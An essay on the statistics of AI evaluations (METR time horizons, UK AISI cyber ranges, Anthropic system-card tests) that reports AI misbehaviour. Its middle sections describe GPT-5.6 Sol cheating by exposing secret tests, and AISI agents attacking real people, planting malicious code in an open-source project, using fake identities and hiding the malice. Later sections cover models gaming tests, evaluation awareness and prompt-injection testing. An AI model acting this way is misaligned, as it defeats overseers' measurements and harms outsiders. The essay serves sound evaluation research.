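Miller's formula can even favor no further runs of a task on which the agent rarely misbehaves. A task on which the agent misbehaves 1% of the time adds about 0.01 to the sum behind V_answer, whereas a task that the agent solves half the time adds 0.25. Two or three pilot runs of the first task would very likely all give the same result, and the formula would then favor using the remaining budget elsewhere. That works well for estimating an average, but not for finding rare misbehavior. The international guidance from NAAIMES does not cover the search for rare misbehavior, since it excludes both the interpretation of results and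 propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

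## METR's time horizons: how tasks and runs set the uncertainty

METR, a non-profit, measures AI agents' skill by their *50% time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is how long people typically take on tasks that the agent completes successfully 50% of the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent itself is usually several times faster than the person.

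METR publishes its data and analysis code, along with a 95% interval for each estimate. For the strongest models of 2026, the top of the interval is often about ten times the bottom, and most of that width comes from the choice of tasks.

### From human times to an interval

The suite METR used from January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program checks the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. For example, successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

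The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR calls each attempt a run. METR's page gives six independent runs per task and about 1,000 in total. Six runs on each of 228 tasks would be 1,368, so the total probably dates from the earlier suite of 170 tasks. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) instead gives "typically 8" runs per task, with some variation. The single-task success rates it lists include 25%, 83% and 86%, which fit 2 of 8, 5 of 6 and 6 of 7 successful runs.

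Next, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. For a task of length t, the predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The probability of success is one half at t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed success rates most likely. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family. The weight does not depend on the number of attempts.

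METR computes the interval with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the data already collected. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some can come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, and fits the curve again. The spread of the horizons over many such draws gives the 95% interval.

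### The shortage of long tasks

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6 |

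The first three rows are METR's figures from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a fitting error, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR can put an upper limit on an agent's time horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the agent fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Few longer tasks remained to show where it would start to fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. When METR added the early Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. David Rein of METR had already written of the Opus 4.6 estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

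More attempts at the same five tasks would reduce the uncertainty only a little, because an agent's results on a task tend to repeat. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model shows the same pattern on tasks of 16 hours or more, with a 50% chance of success on each mixed task. Separating the variance from the questions and the variance from the answers, as Miller does, then gives the following standard errors for the model's success rate.

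| Tasks | Attempts per task | Attempts in total | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 22 points |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 19 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 18 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9 points |

Increasing the number of attempts from six to a hundred reduces the error by less than one point. Thirty attempts on 30 different tasks give a much more precise estimate than 500 attempts on five tasks.

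METR (2026) moved its tests to different software in January and ran the original tasks on both systems with five models. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 289 minutes on the old system and 270 on the new one, a difference of 7%, while the interval on the new system ran from 106 to 1,258 minutes. The largest difference among the five models was about 35%, partly because of the software, since two models did significantly better on the old system. The intervals describe how results might vary with a new sample of tasks, and METR notes that they overstate the variation from repeated attempts at the same tasks.

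New tasks narrowed the interval. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new suite also changed the time-horizon estimates, raising GPT-5's by 55% and lowering one early GPT-4 version's by 57%.

A handful of tasks can still dominate a result. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts on four of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about the original suite, in which 14 tasks covered the range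 of lengths that mattered most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none between two and four, and the fitted curve gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

### Errors that every attempt shares

The bootstrap treats the length of each task as known. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. It calculates that 80% of individual contractors' times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR considers the size of that correction very uncertain.

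ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Including the contractors' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction lowered them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, which may be why the trend is more robust than any single estimate.

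The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there can flatten the whole fit. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better results, because the curve could drop more steeply. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

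### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates from one set of attempts. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it tries to improve its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

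| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose that a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, cheats four times, solves it honestly once and fails once. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success and 50% if METR discards those attempts. Running 600 attempts with the same proportions would make each estimate more precise, but it wouldn't change the percentages or show which one to use.

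How to count cheating depends on what the horizon is for. Counting it as failure makes sense for estimating how often the agent will do a job as instructed. That rule may be too harsh for judging what the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is too generous, unless finding holes in the test is the skill being measured.

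Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also explains. Extra attempts could recover some data on tasks where the model cheats only part of the time. A model that cheats on 70% of its attempts at a task has a 12% chance of cheating on all six attempts. But the honest attempts would be a selected group, perhaps those in which the model had found no loophole, so their success rate might not match what the model could do if the tasks had no loopholes.

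All three estimates also depend on how reliably cheating is detected. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then decide on each. Any undetected cheat counts as a success. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models mainly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

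### Estimates since September 2026

METR changed its tests in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for public models. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. This directly addresses the shortage of long tasks, and the horizons are still growing exponentially.

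The update also includes open-ended tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The number of designs determines which success rates this result can rule out.

Estimates of newer models' horizons have the same difficulty at the top end. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of eight minutes to one hour for an OpenAI model released in September 2026, when it works without writing out its reasoning. The estimate uses a separate set of tasks, which Astra has nearly exhausted. For ordinary use with reasoning, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a figure of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated that figure from Anthropic's internal capability index, so it does not rest on attempts at tasks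 of that length.

Naam's main objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates October success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

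These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because the companies' tasks are different and were timed and judged differently. They still matter for interpreting METR's intervals, which cover the uncertainty from sampling similar tasks but not how results would change on a different kind of task. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

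### Rare failures

A 50% horizon describes tasks that the agent fails half the time, and an 80% horizon describes tasks it fails one time in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks or a different method of analysis could change the result considerably.

The fitted curve cannot establish how often a model fails on very easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, it puts the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds and the 99.99% horizon at under a hundredth of a second, a length no one could test. METR also tried a curve that assumes a failure rate of at least one in 200 on every task, however easy. It predicted results on held-out families of tasks about as well as the standard curve, whose failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. The data therefore cannot distinguish a model that almost never fails on easy tasks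 from one that fails once in 200 attempts.

The limits for individual tasks are even weaker. An agent that solves a task in all six runs may still fail it up to 39% of the time, and one that solves it in all eight runs may fail it up to 31% of the time. As on SWE-bench Verified, the score records only whether the result passed.

The review for cheating comes closer to a test for rare misbehaviour, because it examines how the agent reached its result. Finding no cheating in 1,368 attempts would put the 95% upper bound on the cheating rate at 0.2% if attempts were independent, 1.3% if cheating depended entirely on the task, and 3.7% if it depended entirely on the task family. A clean review could still worry METR, which wrote in its report on Sol that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection.

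## UK AI Security Institute tests: ten attempts and 122 runs

METR's estimates for the strongest models depend on a handful of long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, uses even fewer tasks at its highest difficulty. Each of its hardest hacking tests is a single task that a model attempts about ten times. Like METR, AISI calls each attempt a run.

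The best known of these tests is The Last Ones, a *cyber range* (a simulated computer network) that the model has to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's first report on GPT-5.5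 had given 2 of 10.

### Three of ten against six of ten

An exact 95% interval for a success rate leaves out rates that are too low or too high to fit the result. A rate is too low if it would produce at least the observed number of successes less than 2.5% of the time, and too high if it would produce at most that number less than 2.5% of the time. With ten attempts, the intervals are very wide.

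| Result | Observed rate | Rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | up to 26% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | up to 45% |

The last two rows use the one-sided bound for zero events.

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap a great deal, but overlap alone does not settle whether two results differ. Fisher's exact test compares them directly. The two versions of Mythos Preview together succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If those nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six 37% of the time (two-sided p = 0.37), so the doubled success rate could easily be luck. AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

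The newer checkpoint may well be better, since it also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which uses more of the information in each attempt than a count of full successes because it distinguishes an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. AISI's chart shades the area between the best and worst attempts, and that area tends to widen with more attempts. Some models had five attempts at the full budget and others ten, so the shaded areas are not comparable between models.

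### One success and ten failures

One genuine success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, because no model gets through 32 dependent steps by accident. But ten attempts are too few to measure precisely how often the model succeeds, since one success in ten is compatible with any rate between 0.3% and 45%.

The success has to be genuine. According to a July 2026 summary of its work on cheating, AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. A person has to read each successful transcript to be sure the model did what the test intended, which is feasible for three transcripts.

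Ten failures are only weak evidence that a model can't finish the attack, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. The evidence was weaker still for four of the models that AISI compared with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex each had only five attempts at the full budget, and a model with Mythos Preview's observed success rate of 30% would fail all five 17% of the time. Mythos Preview was the first model AISI saw finish the attack, but any of those four might have finished it with more attempts.

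A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can try again. At a 30% success rate, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, and even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 50%. These figures overstate the attacker's chances on a monitored network, where failed attempts might alert the defenders, because AISI's range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

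Cost only partly explains why AISI stopped at ten attempts. AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which would cost about $5,000 with Opus. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299, which would cost about $25,000 with Opus and $360 with DeepSeek.

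In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to save money when estimating averages. But an estimate also looks stable after ten failures in a row, so a tester who wants to rule out a rare success would have to base the stopping rule on the upper bound of the success rate.

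### Failures at one token budget

AISI stopped each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early. The newest models were still making progress when AISI stopped them, and AISI expects they would get further with more tokens. A bound calculated from failures at 100 million tokens therefore applies only to attempts of that length. More attempts would tighten the bound, but it still would not cover an attacker who lets the model work for longer.

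AISI caps its separate suite of shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI keeps the cap because it uses this suite to estimate time horizons, much as METR does, but at an 80% success rate. Without the cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. As on METR's suite, the lack of failures means the results put almost no upper limit on the horizon.

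The six tasks don't establish 80% reliability at that length either. If a model either always or never solves a given task, solving all six rules out only success rates below 61% on similar tasks. AISI has timed few people on these six tasks, and the longest task takes 12 hours. The trend over time is somewhat steadier. Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

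### Twelve of twelve on one network

AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the well-protected network of a research company, and AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every attempt it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

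Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out a success rate below 78% on this network. The result for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because it covers only completed attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful attempt by the model, so some attempts may have ended for practical reasons. If eight of ten attempts had finished and all eight had succeeded, the success rate would be 100% of completed attempts but 80% of those started.

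The 12 successes also come from a single network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but not how many other protected networks it could break into. If a model either always or never succeeds against a given network, the 12 attempts count as one, and one success rules out only the possibility that fewer than 5% of comparable networks are vulnerable. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

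Some errors were also common to all the attempts, so more attempts would not have corrected for them. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, nobody was responding to alerts, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better tools, larger budgets or a human assistant could have improved them.

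### Nineteen actions in 10 of 122 runs

The ranges test whether a model can carry out a requested attack, but in July 2026 AISI learned by accident about attacks nobody had requested. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

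AISI reports that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts for each model can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Attempts | Attempts with an unsanctioned action | Share, with 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10% to 36%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (up to 6.6%) | 0 |
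| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% (4% to 15%) | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were not independent, so counting actions instead of attempts would give a misleading rate of 19 in 122, or 16%, with an interval from about 10% to 23%. AISI writes that the cases clustered into a few connected behaviours and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Willison (2026), a software developer who discussed AISI's technical report, reproduces a timeline in which that agent's actions extend over 34.5 hours. After submitting the malicious code, the agent took further steps to get it accepted and to hide that it was malicious. These later actions resulted from the first, so they add very little information about how often an agent begins this kind of activity.

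Counting attempts is better, but the 10 attempts were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. An unsanctioned action in one attempt could therefore make another more likely in later attempts. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. Both problems affect groups of attempts, so the interval of 4% to 15% is too narrow, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate by how much.

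The share also depends on which models AISI happened to test and how often. If all 122 attempts had used Mythos 5 and it had kept its observed rate, about 26 would have contained an unsanctioned action. The 122 attempts covered only two ranges, so even a narrow interval would describe these two challenges and not hacking tests in general, let alone ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

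OpenAI notes that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but had not explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Clearer instructions might have lowered the rate of unsanctioned behaviour.

Even so, the 10 attempts show that models can behave this way without being told to, which had been a largely theoretical question. A smaller evaluation might have missed this behavior. At the observed rates, ten runs would have included no unsanctioned action 10% of the time with Mythos 5 and 75% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol.

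Detection was also partly luck. AISI's security team reviewed all 122 transcripts, with automated scanning and by hand, only after it noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. The Institute is now auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until it finishes, the lack of reported incidents in those evaluations cannot be treated as a count of zero, so the 3/n bound cannot be applied to them.

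### The September simulations

AISI then built simulations based on what had gone wrong. In them, an agent could attack software outside its task without touching any real system. On 28 September 2026 AISI published results for three OpenAI models, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

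Help Net Security gives these percentages without the number of runs, and whether the difference between the models is statistically reliable depends on that number. The smallest counts that produce the percentages are 7 of 24 for Astra and 1 of 16 for Sol. With those counts, the difference would not be reliable (p = 0.11). If AISI gave each model the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The difference would then be reliable (p = 0.006), with confidence intervals of 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol.

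On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's result would be 0 attacks in 48 runs, which excludes rates above about 6%. It would not show that GPT-5.5 behaves better than Sol. If the two models had the same true rate, a difference at least as large as zero versus three attacks in 48 runs each would occur 24% of the time. These calculations treat the runs as independent, so the evidence is weaker if AISI spread them over a few scenarios.

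Even an exact rate would apply only to this set-up. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra attacked simulated internet targets only occasionally. AISI thinks the main limitation is that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation. That could bias the rate in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it believes nothing is real, or hold back if it suspects a test.

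AISI also tests models for misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its published work includes misalignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and tests in April 2026 of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. These tests need larger samples than the hacking ranges because a reassuring result has to show that a behaviour doesn't happen.

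More samples would still cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of. The September simulations followed from an incident AISI had already seen, and the Institute calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

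## Anthropic's system cards: single requests, simulated scenarios and repeated attacks

AISI's hardest tests consist of one or two tasks. Developers test their own models in many more situations before release, because they have to judge how a model will behave with the public as well as what it can do. Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

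Anthropic's recent system cards report tests with single harmful requests, longer conversations, simulated scenarios and attacks on agents. The percentages may be of replies, conversations, attack attempts or whole scenarios, depending on the test, so the same percentage can mean quite different things.

### Single requests and longer conversations

In a single-turn test, the evaluator sends the model one harmful request and grades the reply. The *harmless-response rate* is the share of replies that the grader accepts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports a slightly lower rate for that model than for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The card's summary of the test doesn't give the two rates or the number of prompts or replies, so readers can't tell from the summary alone how large or how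 certain the decline is.

Small differences between high rates take a lot of data to confirm. If the old model gives harmless replies 99.0% of the time and the new one 98.5%, an evaluator would need about 7,700 independent replies from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 1,000 replies each, the worse model would produce fewer harmful replies than the better one about 14% of the time.

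A single overall rate can also hide a weak area. If 2,000 prompts cover 20 policy areas equally and every reply is harmless, the test excludes an overall rate of harmful replies above 0.15%. Each area has only 100 prompts, so for any one area the test excludes only rates above 3%.

Grading errors also limit what a test can show. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed some decline in Fable 5.2's harmlessness scores but suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong. Suppose 0.1% of replies are really harmful and the grader wrongly flags another 0.5%. The measured rate will then be 0.6%, and five out of every six flagged replies will be harmless. More samples would only make the 0.6% more precise. To find the 0.1%, a person would have to read the flagged replies, which is feasible because 10,000 replies would produce about 60 flags.

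Multi-turn tests put harmful requests into a longer exchange. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in conversations about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. The card's summary again omits the number of conversations. Each conversation is one sample, however many messages it contains, because every reply depends on the earlier ones. If each model had 50 conversations on a topic, and one handled 45 well and the other 40, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally safe models about a quarter of the time.

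The same summary describes a small drop in Opus 5.5's results on election integrity as "within the margin of error". It doesn't give the size of the margin or state whether the changes in the other areas exceeded it.

### The automated behavioural audit

In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model plays the user and steers the model under test through a scenario, and another scores the transcript. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and gives its size as "thousands of simulated scenarios".

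The earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview allows a more exact calculation. According to *Section 4a* of an unofficial online guide to the card, the audit consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or two per scenario. If none of the sessions had contained a particular behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate would have been 0.13%. If the second session in a scenario always turned out like the first, the bound would have been 0.26%. The two figures are close because Anthropic used many scenarios and ran each only twice.

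These bounds apply to audit sessions, and we can infer little about ordinary queries directly from them. The model that plays the user can spend a whole conversation pushing towards misconduct, so a session without misconduct is stronger evidence than a good reply to an everyday question, but only about the situations the auditor creates. If the models that play the user and score the transcripts were trained similarly to the model under test, all of them may miss the same problem, and running more sessions would not expose it.

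How Anthropic summarises the scores also determines whether readers can see a rare event. Suppose a judge scores each of 2,300 transcripts from 1 to 10 for some kind of misconduct. If one transcript gets a 10 and the rest get a 1, the average is 1.004, which would look like 1.0 on a chart. The share of transcripts above a threshold would be 0.04%, which a reader can convert back into a count.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one analysis from Mythos 5.2's audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, a judge scored it from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported the share that scored 6 or more. By this measure, suspicion of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. If the judge missed as many failures as the grader that Broadwater and Broadwater tested, the upper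 bound on the failure rate after 2,300 sessions with no detected failures would be 0.17% instead of 0.13%.

### Success per attempt and success within k attempts

Agents read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in such material so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Evaluators test a model's resistance by attacking it several times in each scenario. They can then report the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one did.

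The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports both the success rate per attempt and the share of environments breached for browser agents. According to VentureBeat, professional testers attacked the model ten times in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, for a total of 1,290 attempts. If 26 of those attempts had succeeded, the rate per attempt would be 2.0%, but the share of environments breached would depend on where the successes fell. It would be 20% if they were in 26 different environments and 2.3% if they were in only three.

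How fast the second measure grows with the number of attempts k depends on how the weakness is spread. The table gives four ways a success rate of 0.1% per attempt could arise.

| How the 0.1% arises | Breached within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 0.1% chance per attempt | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| One scenario in 10 has a 1% chance | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
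| One scenario in 100 has a 10% chance | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| One scenario in 1,000 always fails | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten attempts barely distinguish the first two rows, and a single attempt can't distinguish any of them. To measure what a persistent attacker can achieve in 100 attempts, an evaluator has to make about 100 attempts.

On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and AISI, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview about 0.1% of the time with one attempt. Within 100 attempts they succeeded 4.8% of the time, or 6.1% when the model reasoned at length first, according to *Section 8* of the same online guide. The 0.1% is rounded. If the true rate was 0.05% and every scenario was equally vulnerable, attackers would succeed within 100 attempts 4.9% of the time, which is close to the 4.8% result. The figures are therefore consistent with a small weakness across many scenarios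 and not with a large weakness in only a few, but they can't establish more than that.

Estimating the success rate per attempt from the rate within k attempts is just as uncertain. The Decoder, citing the system card, reports that attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. If every scenario was equally vulnerable, the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 was 0.13%. If attacks always succeeded in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, it was 2.0%. The same two assumptions give a range of 0.38% to 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The ranges overlap, so the improvement within 15 attempts does not prove an improvement at the first attempt, although one is likely.

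On the same test, the rates were 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. If they also share an underlying model, as the 5.2 versions do, the 0.2-point gap may be only noise, though Fable's extra safeguards could also affect it.

Browser-agent results are reported as counts of environments, so they allow a proper interval. The table takes its counts from the guide to the Mythos Preview card and The Decoder's report on Opus 5, and its intervals treat the environments as independent.

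| Model | Environments tested | Environments breached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 148 | 119 (80.4%) | 73% to 86% |
| Mythos Preview | 148 | 1 (0.7%) | 0.02% to 3.7% |
| Mythos Preview with added safeguards | 148 | 0 | up to 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 0 | up to 2.3% |

The fall from 119 environments to one is too large to be explained by sampling error. In the last three rows, however, the difference between one breach and no breaches in 148 environments is not statistically significant, so the test cannot show that the safeguards helped. Opus 5's zero is compatible with a breach in one of every 50 comparable environments. If Anthropic again allowed ten attempts per environment and the attempts were independent, the zero also excludes a success rate above 0.23% per attempt.

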